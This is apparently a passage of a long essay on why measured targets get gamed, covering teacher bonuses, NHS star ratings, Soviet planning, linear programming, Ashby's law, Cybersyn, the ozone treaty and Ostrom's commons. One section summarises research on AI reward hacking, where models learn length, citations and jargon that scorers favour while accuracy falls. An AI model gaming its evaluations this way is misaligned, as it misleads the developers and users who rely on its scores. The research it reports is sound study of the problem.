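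In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, even a small bonus for test scores leads the teacher to spend all her time on the tests, as in the last row of the table. They assume that an hour of either kind of teaching tires her equally. On a fixed salary she has no reason to prefer one to the other, so she divides her time as the head teacher asks. With any bonus for test scores, an hour spent on the tests always pays more. They proved that if a job is worthless without the part that nobody can measure, a fixed wage is better than any bonus proportional to the measured part.

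The proof assumes that people will work a fair amount without a bonus, which is probably true of most teachers. A bonus may still be worthwhile if it increases total effort. If the teacher worked twelve units, with nine on tested skills and three on the rest, her pupils would get about 5.2, slightly more than under the fixed salary. Bonuses are also safer when the two tasks help each other, for instance if practising for a reading test also helps pupils discuss books.

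Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in fast food. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chains at most 10% of their sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the kitchen to sell more burgers today damages her own business, so rewarding her strongly for sales is fairly safe. A hired manager with a sales bonus could neglect the kitchen too, but the company would bear the damage. This fits the theory well, though the chains may have had other reasons for paying the two groups differently.

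The theory also suggests an alternative to abolishing bonuses. A school could assign the tested skills to one teacher, with a bonus, and the untested skills to another on a fixed salary. Neither teacher could then neglect one set of skills for the other, but the school would have to be able to teach the two sets separately.

### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government published yearly ratings of up to three stars for hospitals, ambulance services and other parts of England's National Health Service. Each rating combined about 50 measures, but a few key targets mattered most, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

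Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Since 1996 the government had wanted ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but after the target became part of the star ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and their waiting lists generally did not improve. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

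Some of the improvement existed only on paper. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also disagreed about which emergency calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a limit on how long patients could lie on trolleys by moving the trolleys into hallways and counting them as beds.

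Some improvements were real but harmed other patients. At one major hospital, the eye department saw new patients sooner by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

In patient surveys, the share who reported spending less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later, when the official figure was 96%. So waits probably did get shorter, but patients' experience was never as good as the official figures indicated. The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues later compared England with Scotland and found that the targets had cut waiting times for planned treatment without clearly damaging less closely monitored care. This makes it unlikely that gaming cancelled out the benefits overall, even though it badly harmed some patients.

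Bevan and Hood recommended independent audits of the data, more visits in person and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure, rather than an end to targets. Drivers slow down for a speed camera partly because they cannot tell whether it is switched on. But the government had little incentive to look closely at the figures, because it needed them to be good as much as the hospitals did.

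### Goals that leave something out

Researchers have used similar models to study how an AI system might behave when its goal is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature leaves less room for the others. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could still raise its score by giving up a little more of it.

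One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the last two are hard to measure, so they tell the system to raise only the first two. The site's total value is the sum of these four numbers. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the numbers can add up to no more than 100. In this example, the site starts with high diversity and well-being but little revenue.

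| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the total rises from 16 to 20, so the designers would be right to be pleased. After that, the score keeps rising while the total falls below 16. The last step eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being for an extra 0.1 points.

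The loss in this example is limited because no feature can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers features that can fall much further. If gains elsewhere can't make up for those losses, there is no limit to how badly off the person can end up. But the theorem assumes that nobody changes the goal and that the robot never stops. Designers who checked all four features now and then could stop the system at the second row or give it a new goal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates of this kind can leave people better off.

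More recent work examines how these problems grow as AI systems become more capable. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training, in which developers reward an AI model for responses that score well. They proved that the AI model will put less than ideal effort into any quality the scores don't measure. They call this inevitable, but their proof shows only that some shortfall exists. The shortfall could be very small if the AI model has also absorbed most of what its developers want.

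Wang and Huang also argue that checking becomes harder when a model can use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. A model can misuse each tool alone or combine two of them badly. With T tools, and a share α of all pairs that affect each other, developers have at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

things to check. If every pair matters, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. A developer who writes five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. If only one pair in ten matters, 100 tools require 595 checks, and the same 500 cover most of them. The problem therefore depends heavily on how often tools interact. One check on the final result, such as whether a customer received the right refund, can also catch many different faults.

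A score can work well when selection is loose and fail when it is strict. Suppose 10,000 people sit an entrance exam and ten of them get full marks by stealing the answers. If a college admits the best 1,000, only 1% of its students are cheats, but if it admits the best ten, they all are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) derives a general version of this result. When very large errors in a score are common enough, selecting for ever higher scores first becomes useless and then makes the outcome worse.

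According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), language models often give better answers as their scores rise early in training, but later learn superficial features that the scoring system happens to favour. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small example from legal reasoning. On 84 test items held out of training, the model's answers became longer, used more citations and jargon, and were less likely to reach a conclusion, while their accuracy fell.

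### The debate over planning without markets

Planners who want to run a whole economy face the same problem with millions of goods. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. Suppose it is considering a new railway that would save labour on transport but use steel, coal and workers that other projects need. A private investor can add up the costs because steel and coal have market prices. If the state owns all the steel and coal, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices and the planners have no common unit for comparing a tonne of steel with a year of someone's work.

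The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could set the prices themselves. A central board would announce a price for steel, and the managers of state firms would treat it as fixed. They would choose the cheapest methods and expand production until making one more tonne cost as much as the announced price. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up in warehouses. Lange thought markets found their prices by much the same trial and error.

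Hayek doubted that a central planning board could keep up with economic changes. Many goods, such as a machine built to order, are too specialised for a central list of prices. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that much economic knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half-empty, and that nobody could send all of it to a central office in time. In his best-known example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, and thousands of firms start to use less of it without knowing why it became scarce.

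Lange's board would also have faced the principal-agent problem, since a manager who exaggerated the cost of an extra tonne could produce less and have an easier year.

Hayek was right that prices save people a great deal of effort, but they do this by leaving information out, which can also make them misleading. The price of tin may not reflect the harm done when the mine poisons a river. Prices also give more weight to people with more money. A rich household that buys grain for its horses raises the price of grain, but the hunger of a poor household that cannot afford bread does not. Markets still have an important advantage over most plans because a firm that misjudges its customers loses money and has to change or close, while planners can go on making the same mistake for years if everyone below them reports success.

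### How Soviet planning set and missed its targets

The Soviet Union did not adopt Lange's scheme. Its planning agency, Gosplan, drew up a balance sheet of expected supplies and uses for each important good. If there was too little steel, planners could cut a user's allocation or give the mills a higher target. A higher target meant the mills needed more coal, and the mines then needed more rail wagons, which are made of steel. *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes how staff made these calculations by hand. They rarely had time to work out all the effects of a change, so many firms received targets without the materials to meet them.

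The Soviet government set targets that its own experts thought impossible. The most ambitious version of the first five-year plan called for 10.4 million tonnes of steel in the final year. In 1932 the mills made 5.9 million tonnes, and the government declared the plan complete nine months early.

Managers learned not to exceed their targets by much, because planners usually based next year's target on this year's output, and a very good year made the next one harder. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Former managers who had emigrated told the researcher Joseph Berliner in the 1950s that they also hid capacity, hoarded materials and employed agents to obtain supplies outside the plan. The ministries above them often knew but did not want to expose it, because their own success depended on the same figures.

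Quality suffered because targets usually specified quantity. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans measured output in tonnes. The same year, Aleksei Larionov, the Communist Party's leader in the Ryazan region, promised to triple the region's deliveries of meat to the state. Farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, and officials took animals from villagers and bought meat in other regions. In December Larionov announced that Ryazan had delivered 150,000 tonnes, and the state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour. In 1960 the region could deliver only about 30,000 tonnes, and Larionov killed himself.

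Soviet whalers had a yearly catch target, which rose after good seasons, and crews earned bonuses for beating it. Between 1948 and 1979 the fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported to the international whaling commission. The country had little use for the meat, and the fleets wasted much of it. Biologists who had worked on the ships later released the true records.

Planning worked much better when the government had one overriding aim and someone checked the product. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union built more tanks than Germany from much less steel. Army inspectors stationed in the factories could reject faulty tanks. Soviet shoppers could leave badly made shoes on the shelf, but this had little effect on the factory, which had already met its target.

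### Planning by computer

Soviet planners had little chance of finding the best plan by hand, but the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already found a way to calculate it. In the late 1930s a plywood firm asked him how to divide work among its machines. His answer became the basis of linear programming, a method for getting the most out of limited resources when costs and benefits rise in proportion to output.

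Suppose a workshop has 40 hours of machine time and 60 planks. A table takes one hour and three planks and is worth £4. A chair takes one hour and one plank and is worth £2. If the workshop makes only tables, it runs out of planks after 20 tables and earns £80. If it makes only chairs, it runs out of time after 40 chairs and also earns £80. The best plan is to make 10 tables and 30 chairs, which uses all the time and planks and earns £100.

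The calculation also gives each resource a shadow price, the amount that one more unit would add to the total. With an extra hour, the best plan becomes 9.5 tables and 31.5 chairs, worth £101, so an hour is worth £1. An extra plank is also worth £1. At these prices, a table costs £4 to make and a chair costs £2, so both break even. If someone proposes a £3 stool that takes two hours and two planks, the foreman can reject it because it would cost £4, without knowing anything else about the plan.

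Kantorovich had answered part of Mises's objection, because planners could calculate prices for machines and materials that nobody traded. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies the same result to an imagined economy in which machines do all the work. Consumers still buy finished goods at market prices, and the calculation supplies shadow prices for goods they never buy, such as engines. A plan meets the basic condition for being the best if every activity in use breaks even at these prices and no unused activity would make a profit. A central plan and a market of competing firms must therefore satisfy the same condition.

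This condition describes a finished plan but not how to reach it. In the workshop, tables and chairs break even in any quantity, so a foreman looking only at prices would not know to make 10 tables and 30 chairs. McAllester's model is also linear and describes a single moment, so it leaves open whether an automated economy would keep serving consumers as its technology changed.

Other writers have argued that computers make the calculation practical. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. A few years later, Chile tried to link its nationalised factories to a central computer in Project Cybersyn. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell made the most detailed case in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They pointed out that most products need only a few direct inputs,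 such as flour and ovens for bread, which makes it much easier to calculate the total labour behind each product. They estimated that a supercomputer of the time could do this for millions of products in minutes. Under their plan, shoppers would pay with tokens earned by working. If shoppers were willing to pay ten tokens for something that took eight hours to make, planners would produce more of it.

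The statistician Cosma Shalizi was much less optimistic in his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. Good commercial software could solve a linear programme of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone who is cold in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same coat in each place as a separate product. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion quantities to choose. The time that the best methods are guaranteed to need grows roughly as the number of quantities to the power of 3.5, so the calculation would take

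1,000^3.5 ≈ 32 billion seconds,

or about 1,000 years. Calculating only the prices would be no easier.

The two estimates differ partly because Cockshott and Cottrell's is for calculating the labour that existing methods of production require, whereas Shalizi's is for finding the best of all possible plans. His formula also gives the time needed for the hardest problems of a given size, and an economy in which most products have few inputs might be much easier to plan. Shalizi doubted that this would help enough, because nearly everything competes for the same workers. Computers and software have improved so much since 2012 that the figure of 1,000 years is certainly out of date. But linear programming also assumes that the thousandth aircraft costs as much to build as the first. Where large fixed costs make this false, nobody has a fast general method.

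Markets also solve this problem imperfectly. Shalizi describes work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can reach stable prices much faster than any known central method. But the outcome depends on who happened to trade with whom, and may not be the best one. A plan calculated by computer would therefore only have to do better than real markets, a much lower standard than perfection.

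### What better computers leave unsolved

AI can reduce how much information an organisation throws away. Farrell and Fourcade contrast the broad categories of older bureaucracies with those of Netflix, which sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups and moves them as their choices change. A planner with such tools could learn much more about what people want than Gosplan did. This weakens Hayek's argument where knowledge already shows up in data. These tools help less with products that nobody has tried yet, because even customers may not know whether they want them.

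Finer categories can also be harder to challenge. Farrell and Fourcade describe how American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black. Anyone could see this on a map, and campaigners could organise against it. Lenders later scored each person, and some now use signals as obscure as a phone's average battery level. Lenders may judge individuals more accurately with scores than they did with maps, but people who don't know why a lender refused them cannot easily correct a mistake or find others with the same complaint.

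Faster computers would not have stopped Larionov from buying meat elsewhere to meet his target. As Shalizi notes, planners need accurate reports of what each factory can do, and no mathematical method can fully protect them from managers who lie. Sensors and automatic records might make some lies harder to tell, but someone would still have to check the sensors.

Someone also has to tell a computer what to maximise. In the workshop, the values of £4 and £2 came from outside the calculation, and if a chair were worth only £1, the best plan would be to make no chairs. Kantorovich avoided this question by maximising the output of a fixed mix of goods, but someone still has to choose the mix. A firm can maximise profit, but planners for a whole economy would have to decide how many towels a hospital bed is worth, and do the same for millions of other goods.

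Shalizi argues that if citizens voted on broad summaries of rival plans, such as more health care and fewer roads, officials would still have to fill in the details, which involve values too. A vote for more health care does not settle whether a village keeps its clinic or a city gets a second heart surgeon. He concludes that people need a way to respond to results as they appear, and writes that he knows of no alternative to markets that does this as well for ordinary goods.

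## When deliberate steering has worked

A planner who can see results as they appear also needs useful ways to respond to them. In the 1950s, Ashby stated this condition, called requisite variety, as a quantitative law. Chile's socialist government later tried to run its factories by that law.

### How many responses a controller needs

Suppose rain raises a lake each night by a whole number of inches from 1 to 12. Each morning a keeper can use a sluice to lower the water by 0, 3, 6 or 9 inches. She wants the lake to end up at the same level every day.

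| Overnight rise (inches) | Sluice lowers the lake by | Final level above normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 10, 11 or 12 | 9 | 1, 2 or 3 |

The keeper cannot get below three final levels, however cleverly she chooses. With 12 possible rises and only 4 settings, she has to use at least one setting for three or more different rises, and that setting leaves a different level after each of them. In general,

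number of outcomes ≥ disturbances / responses = 12 / 4 = 3.

In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected this rule to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a signal.

The keeper can add responses or reduce the disturbances. A sluice with 12 settings, from 0 to 11 inches, would leave the lake exactly 1 inch up every morning. If she instead digs a basin upstream that evens out the rain, so that only four different rises reach the lake, four well-chosen settings are enough. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this second method buffering and gives it its own term in the formula. Buffering can backfire, as it did for the German foresters who planted identical spruces. They reduced the variety they had to manage, but they also removed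 the variety that had kept the soil fertile.

Suppose there are 12 lakes, each of which may rise by any of four amounts. An office in the capital that sends the same order to every lake has four possible responses, while 12 keepers who each choose their own setting have 4¹², or about 16.8 million. This is the main reason Ashby's law favours passing decisions to local units. Local control works less well if the lakes drain into one another, because a keeper who protects her own lake may flood the one below, so someone has to coordinate the keepers.

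Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that Ashby's law is only a limited tautology. The law is indeed a matter of counting, and it assumes that one response gives different results against different disturbances. A high enough sea wall breaks that assumption because it keeps out small and large waves equally well. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, adds that applying the law to institutions and nations is more art than science. Nobody can list every kind of disturbance in an economy, so the law is probably more useful for finding problems a government has no answer to than for measuring how much control the government has.

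### A planned economy with local control

The British management consultant Stafford Beer built a theory of organisation on Ashby's law. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at Chile's state development agency, invited him to help manage the firms that Allende's government was nationalising. The result was Project Cybersyn. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) recounts its history.

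The team connected factories to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages over wires. Each factory was to send a few daily figures, such as output, stocks of raw materials and the number of absent workers. A program called Cyberstride, running on a single large computer, looked for unusual changes. It was meant to warn the factory's own managers first. If they failed to solve the problem within an agreed time, the warning would go to the officials responsible for that branch of industry and then, if they also failed, to higher levels. This was meant to keep the few people at the top from being overwhelmed with figures.

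The project also included an economic simulator for testing policies and, as the New Statesman describes, a hexagonal operations room with screens and seven white fibreglass swivel chairs. The room remained a prototype. By May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined the system, many only in part.

In October 1972 truck owners who opposed Allende went on strike, and 40,000 to 50,000 trucks stopped work or blocked roads. Officials used the telex machines to find out who was still loyal and which roads were open. According to Americas Quarterly, they guided about 200 trucks into Santiago this way. In his notes on *Project Cybersyn*, Shalizi points out that officials used neither Cyberstride nor the control room, that telegrams would have worked as well, and that some later accounts wrongly credit the network with breaking the strike. The strike ended in November, after Allende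 brought military commanders into his cabinet. Medina told WNYC Studios' *Cybernetics for the People* that the system did work, "but not as you would expect it to."

Cybersyn is good evidence that a poor country could quickly build a telex network linking its factories, but it provides almost no evidence about whether planning with that network would work. The army's coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn whether early warnings raised production, or whether managers would keep reporting honestly once their superiors judged them by the figures. Soviet managers in that position did not report honestly. New Socialist quotes Beer as saying he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", but a minister in a crisis could have used the same telex lines to give orders directly to every factory. Chile's inflation had also reached several hundred per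 cent by the time of the coup, so even a longer trial would have been hard to interpret.

### Ozone, smallpox and inflation

Other attempts at steering lasted long enough to produce measurable results.

| | Ozone layer | Smallpox | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who set the goal** | Governments, by treaty in 1987 | Member states of the World Health Organization, in 1959 | Governments and central banks, from 1990 |
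| **How they sensed results** | Measurements of the air, and countries' own reports | House-to-house searches and weekly case reports | Monthly price statistics |
| **How they held defectors** | Limits on trade with non-members, and money for poorer countries | Persuasion, rewards and sometimes force | Central banks that ministers cannot overrule |
| **What it cost** | About $235 billion by 2060, in Environment Canada's 1997 estimate | About $300 million from 1967 | Often high unemployment at first |

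The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but its members tightened the limits several times as evidence came in, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries had more time and a fund to help pay for new equipment.

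The Montreal Protocol's trade limits changed the choice that had trapped the Staffordshire potters. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs, but it could not trade them with members. This penalty grew as more countries joined, and eventually every country ratified the treaty.

In 2018, scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Another team traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back. The ozone treaty's members could check countries' reports against air measurements, while Soviet planners mostly had to rely on what their factories reported.

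Countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol. These chemicals break down slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* estimates that their level above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared.

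The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reported that ozone loss in the 2025 hole peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years. Unusually strong winds around Antarctica had trapped cold air, which helps chlorine destroy ozone. Paul Newman, NASA's former ozone chief, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at the peak they reached in the year 2000.

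The treaty's last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Only the executive summary of its successor, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published so far. The full report is due at the end of the year.

Those dates may slip because the treaty exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators expected only 0.5% to escape and production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a *Nature Communications* study that found this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At that rate, recovery outside the polar regions could come about seven years later. Such problems are also becoming harder to detect under the treaty. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global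 monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays a WMO warning about the loss of measurements, and in November the treaty's members failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

The campaign against smallpox had to change its method more than its goal. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up the campaign in 1967, the disease still infected at least 10 million people a year and killed about 2 million. The WHO planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for that. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, and vaccinated the people around each patient. The outbreak stopped although most people in the region remained unvaccinated.

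This method of finding and surrounding smallpox outbreaks spread to other countries. In India, health workers searched more than 100 million homes and paid rewards to people who reported cases. The historian Paul Greenough has documented that some teams in India and Bangladesh also broke into houses and vaccinated people by force. Somali officials undermined the campaign by hiding an outbreak in 1976. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

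Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal hosts, nearly every patient had an obvious rash, and one dose of a heat-resistant vaccine protected people for years. In Ashby's terms, a single response worked against almost every disturbance, but local teams still had to decide where to use it.

Inflation, by contrast, can always return. New Zealand's inflation was around 10% or more for much of the 1970s and 1980s. In 1990 its government and central bank agreed on a target of 0% to 2%. A central bank raises interest rates when it expects inflation to be too high, which discourages borrowing and spending. Ministers might be tempted to cut rates before an election, so the law left those decisions to the bank and made its governor answerable for the target. By the end of 1991 inflation was about 1%, but unemployment had reached about 11%.

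Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, and for the next fifteen years inflation mostly stayed between 1% and 3%. It reached 11.1% in October 2022, after the pandemic and a jump in gas prices, and was back at the 2% target in May 2024. The Bank of England had raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25%, though falling gas prices accounted for a good part of the decline. A rise in gas prices increases inflation and reduces output. A central bank with one main tool can counter one of these effects only by making the other worse, so the target is attainable partly because it covers only inflation.

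It is harder to show that inflation targets themselves lowered inflation. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell in both groups. It fell further in the countries with targets, but only because they had started with higher inflation, and unusually high inflation tends to fall anyway. Carlos Eduardo Gonçalves and João Salles later compared 36 emerging economies and found that inflation fell further in those with targets, even after accounting for its starting level. Targets may help most where people have little other reason to trust the central bank.

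### Governing without a ruler

Anarchists could reply that states organised all of these successes, and that some relied on force. Their best evidence comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who was not an anarchist. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, much as Alexander's fish farmers ruin their lake, and he saw private ownership or state control as the remedies. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) showed that many communities had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without relying on either.

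One of Elinor Ostrom's cases was Alanya, a Turkish fishing town with about a hundred local fishers. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best places to set their nets. They eventually listed the sites, spaced so that one net did not block the next, and drew lots for them each September. Each fisher moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. Monitoring took almost no extra effort, because a fisher who found someone else at his site knew at once who was cheating. The others backed him because they would need the same protection later.

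Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with ones that had failed, including other Turkish fisheries, and drew out eight features of those that lasted:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's share of the work matches their share of the benefit.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who watch for cheating are users or answer to them.
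5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The state lets them make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of small groups nested inside bigger ones.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such communities in 2010 and concluded that the evidence supported the principles well. They also made the principles more precise, for example by separating clear rules about who may use a forest from clear boundaries of the forest itself, since a community can have one without the other. Most of the studies described particular places, and researchers may have preferred places with interesting institutions, so the review is stronger evidence that these features accompany success than that they cause it.

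This is stronger evidence than the anarchists had in Spain, where self-managed factories and farms lasted less than three years before Franco's victory. It supports the anarchists' claim that people can make and enforce rules for themselves, and Baker's point that practising self-government builds the habits it needs. It gives less support to the idea that people can do without a state. The seventh principle requires a government that leaves the users alone, and some groups needed the government's help as well. Water users near Los Angeles, for instance, settled their rights to groundwater through the state's courts.

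Ostrom's cases were also small, each involving between 50 and 15,000 people within a single country. She excluded situations in which the users could seriously harm outsiders. The Staffordshire potters would not have qualified, since children bore most of the harm. A village that manages its own stretch of river well may still poison the village downstream. Nesting groups inside larger ones can extend the method to many more people, but the groups at the top then have to negotiate on matters affecting people they will never meet.

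### Why the climate has been harder than the ozone layer

Climate policy has been harder to steer because some of these conditions are missing. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to profit from substitutes. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so limiting them affects nearly everyone and threatens some countries' main source of income.

The incentives also differed. In "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The US government had estimated that controlling CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no one else acted, so the United States faced no prisoner's dilemma. For Kyoto, one estimate was that the country would pay $325 billion and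 gain $12 billion in benefits. Later research has raised estimates of climate damage considerably, but other countries still get most of the benefit from any one country's cuts.

The Kyoto Protocol had no effective penalty for staying out, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets, and none faces a trade ban for missing them. The ozone treaty's scientists report at least every four years, but Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time running to agree when the UN's climate panel should publish its next assessments.

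Policy has nevertheless changed the course of emissions. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the UN climate conference in November, puts expected warming at around 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their plans, down from more than 4 °C in some projections made before the Paris Agreement. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement's effect, because the higher projections assumed heavy coal use that might not have happened even without it, and countries often fall short of their plans. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2025.

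The evidence is clearer for single policies. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the European Union's carbon market, which makes power stations and factories pay for permits, prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, about 3.8% of the EU's total, even though permits were cheap for most of that time. Britain made about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012. It began taxing power stations' carbon emissions in 2013 and closed its last coal plant in September 2024.

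Subsidies may have mattered even more. From 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar power, and other countries followed. Manufacturers, most of them eventually in China, learned to make panels cheaply, and prices fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. A country can now build solar power for selfish reasons, much as chemical companies could profit from replacing CFCs. The ozone treaty has also helped directly, because its members agreed in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production of hydrofluorocarbons peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

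### The failures that people forget

Studying only successes, such as smallpox eradication, can make steering look easier than it is and suggest that clear goals and good surveillance are enough. The WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, four years before it adopted the same goal for smallpox, and spent far more on malaria. The campaign had a clear goal, a cheap insecticide, trained inspectors and the support of powerful governments. But mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide and parasites to the main drug, and in 1969 the WHO gave up worldwide eradication as an immediate aim. Governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, but it was still infecting children in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

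People who set a goal can also change it to fit the result. New Zealand's inflation went above its 2% ceiling in the mid-1990s, and a new government raised the ceiling to 3% after the 1996 election. In 2011, when its emissions were far above its Kyoto Protocol target, Canada announced that it was leaving the protocol. There may be good reasons for such changes, since the ability to reset a goal is one of the four conditions of control. But a historian who compared later results only with the goals then in force would find that New Zealand met its target more often than before and that Canada had no missed target.

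The ozone treaty stands up well to this suspicion, because its members tightened their goal while they were meeting it. Newman and his colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which production of CFCs and similar chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

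## Whether corporations and markets are a guide to powerful AI

People have sometimes managed to steer states, firms and markets, but have often failed. If these institutions resemble powerful AI, their history may show what to expect from it and how to control it. Writers have made this comparison for more than seventy years but have drawn contradictory conclusions from it.

### Machines of flesh and blood

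In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned against letting machines that learn make decisions for people, because the machines might decide in ways nobody would accept. He extended the warning to "bureaus and vast laboratories and armies and corporations". When an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, he wrote, it matters little that they are flesh and blood.

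One of his illustrations was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. They get the money, but only because their son dies in an accident at work and his employer sends them £200 in compensation.

Later writers applied the idea to corporations in particular. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) thought there was very little risk of intelligent robots taking over, but argued that corporations are artificial agents that already share the planet with people. A 2013 blog post made a similar claim in its title, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. The singularity is a hypothetical moment when AI starts to improve so fast that it transforms human life.

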